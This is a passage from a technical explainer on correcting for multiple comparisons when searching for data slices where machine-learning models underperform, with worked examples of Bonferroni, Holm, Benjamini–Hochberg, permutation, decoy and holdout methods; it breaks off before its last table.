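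| Word | Tweets | Exact p-value | Harmless words expected at or below this p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "though" | 343 | 0.000000004 | 0.00002 |
| "which" | 98 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| "wouldn't" | 38 | 0.004 | 20 |
| "reading" | 72 | 0.072 | 360 |

The developer can then compare the last column with the number of words that have p-values this small. If 200 words have a p-value of 0.004 or less, only about a tenth of them are likely to be harmless, and "wouldn't" is worth examining. If only 25 do, most of them are probably harmless. The list stops being useful roughly where it contains no more words than chance would produce. Correction procedures turn this comparison into a rule.

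The number of features tested matters as much as the p-value. "No idea" has an exact p-value of 0.00004, which looks safe in a search of 5,000 single words. But "no idea" is a pair, and a search that includes pairs might test 50,000 features. Up to two harmless features would then be expected to do as well by chance.

The number of tests also affects what a developer can say about a single feature in the ranking. In their abstract, Graliński and colleagues say their tool finds features that lower the score in a way that "cannot be ascribed to chance". Unlike the order of the features, that claim depends on the number of tests. It holds for "though", which would stand out even in a search of millions of words, but the p-value of "wouldn't" doesn't support it. The classifier also does badly on positive tweets with "not", "can't" and "never", which is some reason to think the problem with "wouldn't"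 is real, but that argument relies on the meaning of the words, not on the ranking.

Some recent searches don't use p-values. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses language models as agents that look for unwanted behaviours in other models. One task is to check whether an image generator draws too many right-handed people when the prompt doesn't mention handedness. The paper compares several approaches that report findings from raw rates or the agent's own judgment, without a statistical test. An agent that can try hundreds of ideas in an afternoon will find some high rates by chance, and nobody can tell how many without a record of the ideas it dropped.

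### Comparisons that nobody counts

Even a developer who corrects for 5,000 words may have made many more than 5,000 comparisons. They may have tried several cutoffs for a "long" sentence, switched from accuracy to log loss after finding no difference in accuracy, or lowered the minimum support until an interesting slice appeared. Ten independent tests at 0.05 have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Slices made with ten different sentence-length cutoffs overlap heavily, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. If the developer reports only the cutoff that gave a significant result, readers won't know about the other nine tests.

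Looking at charts has the same effect. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) describes a hypothetical charity worker who compares ten years of donor data, one chart per year, to see which thank-you gift made people donate again. The data are random, but the year of the USB drive stands out with a p-value of 0.028. Ten such comparisons have a 25% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. The worker tells colleagues only about the USB drive, so they have no reason to account for the other nine comparisons.

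Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people make this mistake. They gave 28 students a tool for drawing and filtering charts, and artificial data about either shoppers or sleepers. The students all had some experience with data analysis and had taken at least an introductory statistics course. They had up to 15 minutes to write down any reliable observations. Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew which observations were true.

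The students reported 155 findings, and over 60% were false. Among findings that claimed a pattern existed, such as a correlation between age and spending, the proportion that were false averaged 74% per student. Students who rated their statistical knowledge more highly were not significantly more accurate, although 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

The researchers then went through a recording of each session with the student, using eye-tracking data to identify comparisons that the student had made but not written down. They found 620, four for every reported finding. This allowed them to test the findings in different ways:

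| How the researchers tested the findings | Average share of false findings among those that passed |
|---|---|
| No test | 74% |
| Same data, correcting for the reported findings only | 11% |
| Same data, correcting for unreported comparisons too | about 5% |
| New data | about 5% |

The researchers used a standard correction that aimed to keep the share of false findings at 5%. They applied it correctly to everything the students wrote down, but when it left out the unreported comparisons, the share was twice as high as intended.

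The 74% error rate depends on how the data were made. The shopping data had 12 columns, which form 66 pairs, and only six pairs were truly related. Someone who picked pairs at random would be wrong 91% of the time. Zgraggen and colleagues warn that the error rate may differ greatly with other people, tools and data. It would be lower for a test set in which many features really do cause errors.

Better charts may help somewhat. In an online experiment in *Odds and insights*, people saw confidence intervals for several profits and decided which profits were real. Some ways of showing uncertainty led to fewer false discoveries than testing without correction, but people still did worse than an ideal statistical procedure.

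*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on slices, from a study of a model that detects objects in photographs. Two algorithms grouped images with many errors, and 15 people looked at 20 images from each group and described where they thought the model did badly (an invented example is "stop signs in the snow"). The researchers checked 180 descriptions by finding up to 40 new images that matched each one and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

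People did better with the algorithms' groups than with a random sample of errors. But among the algorithms' groups, the number of images that fitted a description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. This makes sense because each group was chosen for its errors, so 18 of its 20 images may show snow even though the model detects most other snowy stop signs. Different people often described the same group differently. Each group therefore allows many possible slices, and a person may consider several before writing one down.

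## Correcting for the number of comparisons

A correction makes the p-value threshold stricter to allow for the number of features tested. How strict it should be depends on which error rate the developer wants to limit. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of reporting at least one false slice. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false slices among those reported. Four false slices in a list of 40 would count as a familywise error, but a false discovery rate of 10% allows that many on average.

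For a debugging list, controlling the false discovery rate usually makes more sense than guarding against even one false discovery. A developer who reads examples from 40 slices loses little time on four false ones, and a stricter threshold might exclude ten real weaknesses. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, look for groups of people whose earnings rise with a college education. They point out that when there are many groups, guarding against even one false discovery can leave very few selected.

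A published claim needs a limit on the familywise error rate, which is the chance that the list contains any false positives. Readers may see only one slice from the list, and a false discovery rate of 10% doesn't mean that this slice has a 10% chance of being a false positive. The risk is higher for slices that barely made the list and lower for those at the top.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, similarly distinguish flagging a group on which a model does badly from certifying a group on which it does well. Wrongly flagging a group leads to an unnecessary check, but wrongly certifying one may put a harmful model into use. They therefore limit the false discovery rate for flags and the familywise error rate for certificates.

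### One list of ten p-values

Suppose a developer tests ten features of the questions in a test set and wants to keep either kind of error rate at 5%. The table gives the p-values and the threshold each method applies to them.

| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "except" | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| "how many" | 0.0031 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
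| "percent" | 0.0054 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| "before" | 0.0068 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| "not" | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| "least" | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| "if" | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| "who" | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| "city" | 0.44 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| "year" | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, seven of the ten features have p-values below 0.05. The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.005, and only "except" and "how many" pass. If all ten features were harmless, the expected number of false positives would be at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. The chance of at least one false positive can't be higher than the expected number, so the familywise error rate is at most 5%, however much the features overlap.

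*Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It selects four features and stops at "not". It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's method. Suppose *h* of the features are harmless. When Holm's method reaches the first harmless one, at least *h* features are left, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*h*. The chance that any of the *h* harmless features has a p-value that low is at most *h* × 0.05/*h*, or 5%.

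Holm's method never selects fewer features than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity. But the gain is small in a long list. After 50 discoveries among 5,000 words, Holm's method still divides the significance level by 4,950, while Bonferroni divides it by 5,000.

*Benjamini–Hochberg* limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level *q*, here 0.05. It compares the *r*-th smallest of *m* p-values with a threshold of *q* × *r*/*m*. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and selects the feature it belongs to, along with every feature that has a smaller p-value. In the example, that feature is "least", so the method selects six features. They include "not", even though its p-value of 0.027 is above its own threshold of 0.025.

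The rule can be understood as estimating the share of selected features that are harmless. If the developer selects everything with a p-value up to 0.029, they should expect at most 10 × 0.029 = 0.29 harmless features among the six, or 4.8%. Selecting "if" as well would give 0.41 out of seven, or 5.9%, which is over the limit. For the tweet classifier, a search of 5,000 words should turn up about 0.5 harmless words with a p-value as low as that of "which" (0.0001). Bonferroni would not select "which", because its threshold is 0.00001. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit would select it if at least five words had p-values that low.

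The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Slices overlap, so their tests are rarely independent. Cherian and Candès prove that when each prediction is scored right or wrong, tests on overlapping slices have the required dependence if the test set is large and the developer compares each slice with a benchmark error rate known in advance. They expect the method to work outside these conditions. In simulations, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit even when the benchmark was estimated from the data or the scores were graded.

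Redundant slices make the false discovery rate look better than it is. Suppose a list has 18 variations on "how many", all caused by one real weakness in counting, and two unrelated false slices. Only 10% of the slices are false, but a developer who groups them by cause will find three supposed weaknesses, two of which don't exist. This is another reason to merge near-duplicate features before the search.

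### Shuffling the errors to account for overlap

Bonferroni and Holm's method are too strict when features overlap. If 20 words always occur in the same tweets and each has a p-value of 0.004, Bonferroni multiplies it by 20 and gets 0.08, although there was really only one test. The *max-T* method avoids this by measuring how large the biggest lift in the whole list would be by chance:

1. Shuffle the errors among the items and leave every item's features as they are.
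2. Recompute the lift of every feature and record the largest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. For each feature, count the shuffles whose largest lift is at least as big as the feature's real lift.

With *B* shuffles, the corrected p-value is (1 + that count)/(*B* + 1). In each shuffle, the 20 identical words all have the same lift, so they affect the maximum no more than one word would, and their corrected p-value stays at about 0.004. Repantis and colleagues used 499,999 shuffles and ignored the sign of the lift to also find features with unusually few errors.

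Comparing raw lifts causes problems when some features are much rarer than others. Suppose a list includes 1,000 harmless words that each occur in ten tweets, and the error rate is 14%. In more than half of the shuffles, at least one of these words will have six or more errors, a lift of about 46 points. "Though", with its lift of 12 points, could never pass. The usual solution is to convert each lift to a p-value and record the smallest p-value in each shuffle. A 46-point lift on ten tweets can then be compared with a 12-point lift on 343 tweets.

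Repantis and colleagues note that the familywise guarantee is certain only when none of the features is related to the errors. If some are, the guarantee requires further conditions, such as that the real weaknesses don't change how the harmless features behave under chance.

The same idea works for a search that has no fixed list of features. In *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for groups of patients who live unusually long or die unusually early. They shuffle the outcomes many times, repeat the whole search on each shuffled copy, and compare the groups they find with those from the real data. If they find several groups in the real data, they also apply a Bonferroni correction. They compute p-values from a normal curve, which is risky because the best result of a search tends to have a skewed distribution. Counting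 how many shuffled runs produce a result at least as extreme as the real one is safer.

A developer could check SliceLine's top slice on LongBench v2, which has an error rate of 93%, by shuffling the errors 99 times, running SliceLine each time, and counting how often the top score was at least as high as with the real errors. If it never was, the p-value would be 0.01, which would already account for every combination that SliceLine considered.

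### Features too rare to count

Some features can be left out of the correction altogether. A word that occurs in *m* items has its smallest possible p-value when the model gets all *m* of them wrong. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

smallest p-value = C(*E*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*),

for *E* errors among *N* items. The statistician R. E. Tarone pointed out that if this value is above the threshold, the feature can never be a false positive. Bonferroni adds up each harmless feature's chance of passing, and a feature that can't pass adds nothing to the sum.

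Suppose a search covers 50,000 words and pairs, of which 45,000 occur in five items or fewer, and the error rate is 14%. The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05/50,000 = 0.000001. But a feature that occurs in five items or fewer can't have a p-value below about 0.00005. If the developer counts only the other 5,000 features, the threshold rises to 0.00001, which the 45,000 rare features still can't reach. The threshold is therefore ten times less strict, and the chance of any false positive is still at most 5%.

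In general, the developer looks for the smallest number *k* such that no more than *k* features can reach a p-value of 0.05/*k*. This is also a principled way to choose a minimum support. The method uses the total number of errors but not which items they fall on, so it doesn't favour features that happen to look bad.

Tarone's method matters most for combinations, because nearly all of them are rare. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* looks for patterns of connections that are more common in one set of networks than in another. With seven nodes there are about 10¹⁴ possible patterns, so plain Bonferroni would require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

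The method was long impractical because it seemed to require counting how often every pattern occurs. A 2013 algorithm called LAMP solved this with frequent-itemset mining, the technique behind DivExplorer. When LAMP finds a pattern that is too rare, it skips all the longer patterns that contain it.

LAMP is still too strict because it ignores overlap. In *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015) measured its actual familywise error rate at between a half and a hundredth of the intended rate, depending on the dataset. Their program, Westfall–Young light, combines Tarone's idea with shuffling and records the smallest p-value in each shuffle. This brings the error rate close to the intended one, so the program can detect weaker patterns. On some datasets it was about 1,000 times faster than an earlier program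 that did the same thing. They recommend 10,000 shuffles but found that 1,000 may be enough when time is short.

These methods limit false patterns but not redundant ones. Hedderich and colleagues say that in practice the methods return hundreds of thousands of significant patterns, even on small datasets. A developer who uses them still needs a way to choose a short list of patterns, such as PREMISE.

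### A budget for an open-ended search

Bonferroni, Holm's method and Benjamini–Hochberg all need the full list of tests before they can select anything. A search like Slice Finder's has no complete list, because the user can always ask for more slices. Chung and colleagues therefore use *alpha-investing*, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008.

The search starts with a budget, for example 0.05, and uses some of it on each test. If a test at threshold *a* finds nothing, the budget falls by *a*/(1 − *a*), which is slightly more than *a*. If the test finds a slice, the budget grows by a fixed amount, for example 0.05. The search can continue while any budget is left, even if the total number of tests is unknown.

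Slice Finder uses a policy called "Best-foot-forward", which stakes the whole budget on every test. On three features from the earlier list, it would work like this:

| Feature | p-value | Budget before | Threshold | Result | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "except" | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.048 | report | 0.10 |
| "how many" | 0.0031 | 0.10 | 0.091 | report | 0.15 |
| "who" | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.130 | don't report | 0 |

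The third test uses up the budget, so "percent" and "before" would never be tested, although their p-values are far lower than that of "who". The order of the tests is therefore very important. Slice Finder starts with simple, large slices, where a real weakness is easiest to detect. A more cautious policy that used a tenth of the budget each time could continue after many failures, but its first threshold would be only about 0.005.

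The thresholds can rise above 0.05 because alpha-investing limits a kind of false discovery rate. Each discovery allows a few more false ones, as in Benjamini–Hochberg. Chung and colleagues define this rate as the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. That can't be quite right, because if a model had no real weaknesses, every discovery would be false and the ratio would be 1. Foster and Stine add a constant to the denominator, which solves this problem.

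Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg on the census data. Alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg had more power than Bonferroni, meaning they detected more of the real weaknesses. Alpha-investing was slightly more accurate overall.

The paper contradicts itself about false discovery rates. It first says that alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg had higher rates than "BH", which compares Benjamini–Hochberg with itself. "BH" is probably a typo for "BF", the paper's abbreviation for Bonferroni. But a few lines later, the paper says that Bonferroni is conservative and has a high false discovery rate. The first claim, once corrected, is more plausible, since Bonferroni keeps only the slices with the strongest evidence. The comparison is therefore some evidence that alpha-investing finds more real slices than Bonferroni, but not that it reports fewer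 false ones.

### Filtering by lift before testing

To exclude trivial differences, Slice Finder tests only slices whose effect size reaches a threshold, usually 0.4. But it measures effect size on the same items that it uses for the test. It drops slices with small effects without using any of the testing budget, even though it has already calculated their effect sizes from their errors.

The problem is worst for small slices. Suppose a slice contains 25 people out of many thousands, and their losses vary as much as everyone else's. An effect size of 0.4 then means a *t* of about 0.4 × √25 = 2 and a p-value of about 0.03. The first threshold in the budget example was 0.048, so every slice of this size that passes the filter also passes the test. Among 1,000 harmless slices of 25 people, about 30 would pass the filter by chance. If the search reached them with any budget left, it would report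 them all, and each one would increase the budget. For a slice of 400 people, an effect size of 0.4 means a *t* of 8, which almost never occurs by chance, so the filter does no harm.

Other corrections fail in the same way. Suppose 5,000 harmless words all occur in the same number of items, and a developer keeps the 100 with the largest lifts. Their p-values will be about 0.02 or lower. If the developer applies Bonferroni to only these 100 words, the threshold is 0.0005, and about 2.5 words will pass on average. With the correct threshold, based on all 5,000 words, the average would be 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg with a limit of 10% would select all 100 words, because the largest p-value, 0.02, is below 0.10.

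Repantis and colleagues avoid this by applying Benjamini–Hochberg to every eligible property, including those with small lifts. In their separate analysis of 34 properties of LongBench v2 questions, the density of names had a p-value of 0.00825. Correcting for all 34 properties raises this to 0.28, whereas correcting for only the 20 with a gap of at least 10 points would have raised it to 0.165. Neither value is below 0.10, but the difference could easily matter in another case.

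Filtering by support doesn't cause this problem. Filtering by lift after the correction is also safe with Bonferroni or Holm's method, since removing slices can't add a false one. With Benjamini–Hochberg, filtering by lift afterward may remove mostly real slices and leave a higher share of false ones.

Another way to ignore trivial differences is to change the null hypothesis. Cherian and Candès test whether a group's error rate exceeds the benchmark by more than a chosen tolerance. The p-value is

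1 − Φ((*d* − *ε*) / *s*),

where *d* is the observed difference, *ε* is the tolerance, *s* is the standard error and Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. For "though", the difference is 12 points and the standard error about 2.4. With a tolerance of 5 points, the p-value is about 0.002. That would be good evidence of a weakness larger than 5 points if someone had suspected the word in advance, but it isn't enough in a search of 5,000 words. The search establishes that the classifier does worse on "though", but it leaves open whether the true difference is more than 5 points.

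### Decoys

Repantis and colleagues propose a method called JANUS that replaces p-values with *decoys*. A decoy is a copy of a real feature whose yes/no labels the program has shuffled among the items. It covers as many items as the original but has no connection with the errors, so its lift comes entirely from chance. If there are *L* real features and *K* decoys, the estimated share of false discoveries at a lift threshold *τ* is

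(*L*/*K*) × *D*(*τ*) / max(1, *R*(*τ*)).

*D*(*τ*) is the number of decoys whose lift is at least *τ* in either direction, and *R*(*τ*) is the same count for the real features. The factor *L*/*K* corrects for any difference in length between the two lists. JANUS tries the lift of each real feature as a threshold and chooses the lowest one for which the estimate is at most 10%.

In an invented example with 40 features and 200 decoys, the counts might be as follows.

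| Lift threshold | Features that reach it | Decoys that reach it | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 | 2 | 0.4/5 = 8% |
| 15 points | 8 | 6 | 1.2/8 = 15% |
| 12 points | 14 | 7 | 1.4/14 = 10% |

The estimate can go up and down as the threshold falls. Here JANUS sets the threshold at 12 points and selects all 14 features. The reasoning resembles that of Benjamini–Hochberg, which gets the expected number of harmless features from the p-values instead of from decoys. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, JANUS applies the same lift threshold to rare and common features, so a long list of rare features would raise the threshold for everything else, as it does when max-T compares raw lifts.

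The researchers applied JANUS and several standard methods to Claude Haiku 4.5's answers on three sets of questions. They applied the methods only to the discovery set, then checked the selected properties on the holdout set. The set about linked tables had 80 questions and ten properties.

| Method | Properties selected, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| p-value of 0.05 or less, no correction | 4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 2 |
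| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 6 |
| Max-T, 5% | 3 |
| JANUS, 10% | 6 |

Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected six of the ten properties, which is more than the uncorrected threshold of 0.05 selected. Its threshold rises with the number of selections and is 0.06 for the sixth-smallest of ten p-values, so two of the six properties must have had p-values between 0.05 and 0.06. Max-T selected one more property than Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, although Max-T is meant to meet a stricter standard. This can happen when properties overlap, and four of the ten were combinations that included a long chain of lookups.

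No method selected any properties on the other two sets, MuSiQue (seven properties, 75 questions) and LongBench v2 (41 properties, 55 questions). Even the uncorrected test selected none, so the corrections did not remove a borderline result.

JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% thus made the same selections on all three sets. They differ much more when no property is related to the errors. To measure this, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times and counted how often each method selected at least one property. Every selection was false, so the share of false discoveries was 100% whenever a method selected anything. The false discovery rate therefore equals the familywise error rate here, and both should be at most 10%.

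| Questions | Properties | Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | JANUS, 10%  |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 | 5.4% | 11.0% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 4.6% | 23.0% |

The figures for Benjamini–Hochberg are below 10% partly because exact p-values from small groups can take only a few values. Gui and colleagues list this as a drawback of the method because it also makes real effects harder to detect.

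JANUS had a false alarm in 23.0% of the runs on LongBench v2 because it used only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If one property has a larger lift than all 100 decoys, *D* is zero, so the estimated false share is also zero and JANUS selects the property. When no property is truly related to errors, all 141 lifts are due to chance. If they were also independent and had no ties, the largest would belong to a property 41/141 = 29% of the time. Overlaps and ties partly explain why the measured rate is somewhat lower.

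More decoys reduce the problem. In another set of 50,000 runs, false alarms fell as follows.

| Decoys | Runs with a false selection |
|---|---|
| 41 | 40.4% |
| 100 | 22.6% |
| 200 | 14.1% |
| 500 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% |

Decoys take little compute to generate, so a developer who uses JANUS should generate at least 1,000 for a list of this length, and more for a longer one. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that any particular number is safe, and they give no guarantee for the false discovery rate. For yes/no features and right/wrong scores, exact p-values with Benjamini–Hochberg are the better choice. This method is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate under known conditions, and it selected the same properties in these tests.

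### Guarantees for many groups at once

A developer may want to know how bad the model could be on each group, including groups where no test found a problem. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals aren't enough for a long list of groups, because about one in twenty will miss the true value. Cherian and Candès compute bounds that have a 95% probability of all being correct at once. The developer can then look through the groups, pick the worst one, and still rely on its bound.

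They use the *bootstrap*, which imitates the random variation in sampling by drawing a new test set of the same size from the original one, with some items repeated and others left out. For each new test set, the program recomputes every group's error rate and records the largest difference from the original rates. The difference exceeded in only 5% of the draws determines the margin for the bounds.

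A single margin wide enough for small groups would be far too wide for large ones, so the program scales each discrepancy by the group's size. It still needs a lower limit on size, such as 1% of the test set, below which the bounds quickly become too wide to be useful.

In one example with 4,000 items, a model predicted ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès checked these ranges on 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input, which ran from 0 to 5. They concluded with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time on every interval of length 2.

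The guarantee is exact only for large test sets. In simulations where all the bounds were intended to hold at once with 90% probability, they did so in 81% of the trials with 200 items and 88% of those with 1,600. A developer with a few hundred items should treat the bounds as somewhat too optimistic.

They also applied their method for flagging groups to the COMPAS risk scores of 6,781 defendants, grouped by combinations of race, sex and age. (The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) With a false discovery rate of 10%, the method flagged nearly every group under 25 as having a false-positive rate more than 5 points above average. Because many of these groups overlap, the flags are better read as one finding about young defendants than as many separate ones.

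Both methods need a list of groups, which is awkward for a numeric feature such as age or question length, because every cutoff makes a different group. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing that covers all the cutoffs with one statistical test. The program sorts the items by length, goes through them in order, and keeps a running total of each item's error minus the average error. If length makes no difference, the total stays fairly close to zero. The test statistic is the total's greatest distance from zero, divided by *σ*√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and *n* is the number of items. A value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.

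Suppose a model gets 20% of 400 questions wrong, with an error rate of 15% on the shortest 300 and 35% on the longest 100. After the shortest 300 questions, the model has made 45 errors where the average rate would give 60, so the total is −15. The standard deviation is 0.4, and the statistic is 15/(0.4 × 20) = 1.88. The p-value is about 0.002 and needs no further correction for the choice of cutoff.

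FairTree runs this test on every feature, applies Bonferroni across the features, splits the items on the strongest one, and repeats the process in each part. Debelak also built a version that uses permutation tests. In simulations with five yes/no features and no real differences, the two versions reported a difference in 2.0% to 5.4% of the datasets. SliceLine, with a weight of 0.9, did so in 94.3% of the datasets with 100 items and in 3.2% of those with 1,000. With a weight of 0.6, it never reported a difference, even when there was a real one. SliceLine's score can't replace a correction, because the same weight can give very different false-positive rates on test sets of different sizes.

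The running total is less sensitive to a weakness at one end of the scale. Suppose the model from the example got 10 of the 20 longest questions wrong and 70 of the other 380. The lift would be 32 points, but the running total would reach only −6 after those 380 questions. The statistic would be 0.75, which is far from significant. A test of only the longest 5%, if that group had been chosen in advance, would give a p-value of about 0.003.

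## Confirming a slice on fresh data

Most corrections depend on an accurate count of the comparisons. A developer who has tried several cutoffs and dropped some ideas along the way rarely has one. They can avoid the problem by testing a slice on items that they did not use to find it:

1. Divide the items at random into a discovery set and a holdout set before looking at any errors.
2. Search the discovery set with any method and any number of attempts.
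3. Write down the slices that survive the search and the rule for passing the next test.
4. Test only those slices on the holdout set.

Each slice's written definition has to be exact enough for a program to apply, such as "more than 25 words" instead of "long". The rule might be to confirm a slice if its one-sided p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of surviving slices.

The correction on the holdout set counts only the slices that the search kept, because the holdout errors had no influence on which slices those were. If a search of 5,000 words keeps ten, the Bonferroni threshold on the holdout set is 0.005 instead of 0.00001. A harmless word among the ten is no more likely to get a low p-value there than a word someone had suspected in advance. This is true however many other ideas the developer tried, even if they kept no record of them.

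The holdout set also gives a fairer estimate of the lift. In the test with linked tables, Repantis and colleagues measured a lift for long lookup chains of 67 points in the discovery set and 48 points in the holdout set. The holdout figure is safer to report, since nobody selected the slice for its errors on those questions.

### Splitting the data or correcting the search

Splitting the data leaves fewer items for both the search and the test, so it could miss weaknesses that a correction on the full data would detect. *Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) compared the two approaches on rules of the form "records with A and B tend to have C". A slice is such a rule, with "the model is wrong" as C.

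He first generated 100 datasets of pure noise, each with 10,000 records and 100 yes/no columns. An uncorrected test at 0.05 returned 1,000 rules, the maximum allowed, for every dataset. Both the holdout method and a Bonferroni correction for all 12 billion possible rules returned none.

The holdout method found the most rules on seven of ten real datasets, and the direct correction found the most on the other three. The holdout method did better when the search was larger. On records of clicks in an online shop, the direct correction found 5,995 rules when rules could have up to two conditions but only 4,073 when they could have up to six, because allowing longer rules made the threshold much stricter. The holdout method found 7,386 rules with the two-condition limit and 7,200 with the six-condition limit.

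Webb got the best results by dropping rules with an uncorrected p-value above 0.05 in the discovery set, which left fewer rules to correct for. Filtering by p-value or lift is safe here because the final test uses different items. He divided the data in half but saw no reason to think this was the best split.

Liu, Zhang and Wong (2012) reported a less favourable result for the holdout method in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*. They planted one rule in each of 100 artificial datasets with 2,000 records. The rule covered 400 records and raised the share of one class among them from 50% to 60%. A method based on shuffling found the rule in almost all the datasets, and a Bonferroni correction found it in 44. The holdout method found it in fewer than 44 but produced the fewest false positives.

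The two studies probably differ partly because they counted the tests differently. For the direct correction, Webb counted every possible rule, including the vast number that applied to too few records to be reported. Liu, Zhang and Wong counted only patterns above the minimum support, which makes the correction much less strict. A developer who has a fixed list of features and a minimum support can count the tests as Liu, Zhang and Wong did, and will usually do better to correct on the full data. The holdout method is more useful when nobody can count the comparisons.

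Medical researchers face the same choice when they look for groups of patients who respond to a drug. Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* that researchers are left with no group if every candidate fails the second test. In their study of college education, Gui and colleagues avoid splitting the people. They hide part of the information about every group while the analyst chooses, then use the hidden part for the test. Their method relies on comparing matched people with and without a degree, so it doesn't carry over directly to slices.

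### How many items a confirmation takes

Suppose the model has accuracy *a*₀ outside the slice and *a*₁ inside it. The number of slice items needed in the holdout set is about

*n* = [*z*₁√(*a*₀(1 − *a*₀)) + *z*₂√(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁))]² / (*a*₀ − *a*₁)².

Here *z*₁ depends on the p-value threshold and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%, while *z*₂ depends on the power, the probability of detecting the weakness if it is real, and is 0.842 for 80%. For a fall from 86% to 74%, as with "though", the formula gives (0.571 + 0.369)² / 0.12², or about 61 items.

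The next table also gives the number of tweets a developer would have to collect to get that many containing a word as rare as "though", again assuming that 343 of 20,000 tweets contain it.

| Accuracy in the slice | Slice items, one slice tested | Tweets | Slice items, ten slices tested | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 23 | 1,400 | 42 | 2,400 |
| 74% | 61 | 3,600 | 111 | 6,500 |
| 81% | 325 | 19,000 | 599 | 35,000 |

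The formula treats the accuracy outside the slice as known, which is reasonable when there are thousands of other items. An exact test needs slightly more items than the table shows.

A holdout set of half the 20,000 tweets would include about 170 with "though", enough to confirm a 12-point drop in accuracy but not a 5-point one. "Wouldn't" occurs in only 38 tweets, so about 19 would be in the holdout set. Even if the model's true accuracy on tweets with "wouldn't" were the measured 68%, confirming the drop would take about 30 tweets.

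The lift measured in the discovery set is a poor basis for this calculation because selection exaggerates it. In the earlier example with 1,000 words, the real weaknesses that made the list had a measured lift of 25 points but a true lift of 10. A developer who relied on the measured lift would collect about 15 items per word when 87 were needed. It is safer to plan for the smallest lift worth fixing.

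The same approximation shows how much splitting the data reduces power. Suppose 222 tweets contain a word with a true lift of 12 points, and the search covers 5,000 words. Testing all 222 tweets at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00001 detects the weakness 76% of the time. With a split, the word first has to reach the shortlist on 111 tweets. If the shortlist takes words with a p-value below 0.002, which about ten harmless words would reach by chance, the word is shortlisted 73% of the time. It then has an 80% chance of passing the holdout test at a threshold of 0.005, so the overall power is only 58%.

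### What a small holdout set misses

JANUS, the decoy method of Repantis and colleagues, has a simpler rule for passing. A property is "confirmed" if the gap in error rates goes in the same direction in the holdout set as in the discovery set and is at least 10 points. Both groups of questions must also be large enough. All six properties that JANUS selected in the test with linked tables passed.

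In the 50,000 runs with shuffled errors, the rule cut the share of runs in which JANUS raised a false alarm from 23.0% to 8.5% on LongBench v2, from 11.0% to 3.3% on the linked tables and from 9.9% to 2.6% on MuSiQue. Applying the same rule after Benjamini–Hochberg gave false confirmations in 1.4% to 1.6% of the runs.

The rule therefore removes most false alarms, but it is a weak test in sets this small. With 60 holdout questions and a 50% error rate, a harmless property shared by half the questions will show a gap of 10 points or more in a given direction about a quarter of the time. A significance test at the 5% level would pass such a property at most 5% of the time.

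In a large holdout set, the 10-point minimum causes the opposite problem. If the true gap is exactly 10 points, the measured gap will fall short about half the time, however many items the slice has. If the true gap is smaller, more data makes confirmation less likely. The "though" slice, with a gap of 12 points, would need about 340 items to have an 80% chance of meeting the minimum, compared with 61 to have the same chance of passing the significance test. A minimum makes sense if the developer does not care about smaller gaps, and they should set it well below the gaps they want to find.

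To measure power, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real weakness. The model's error rate was 40% on half of the items and higher on the other half, which had the planted property. The next table shows how often JANUS selected and then confirmed that property.

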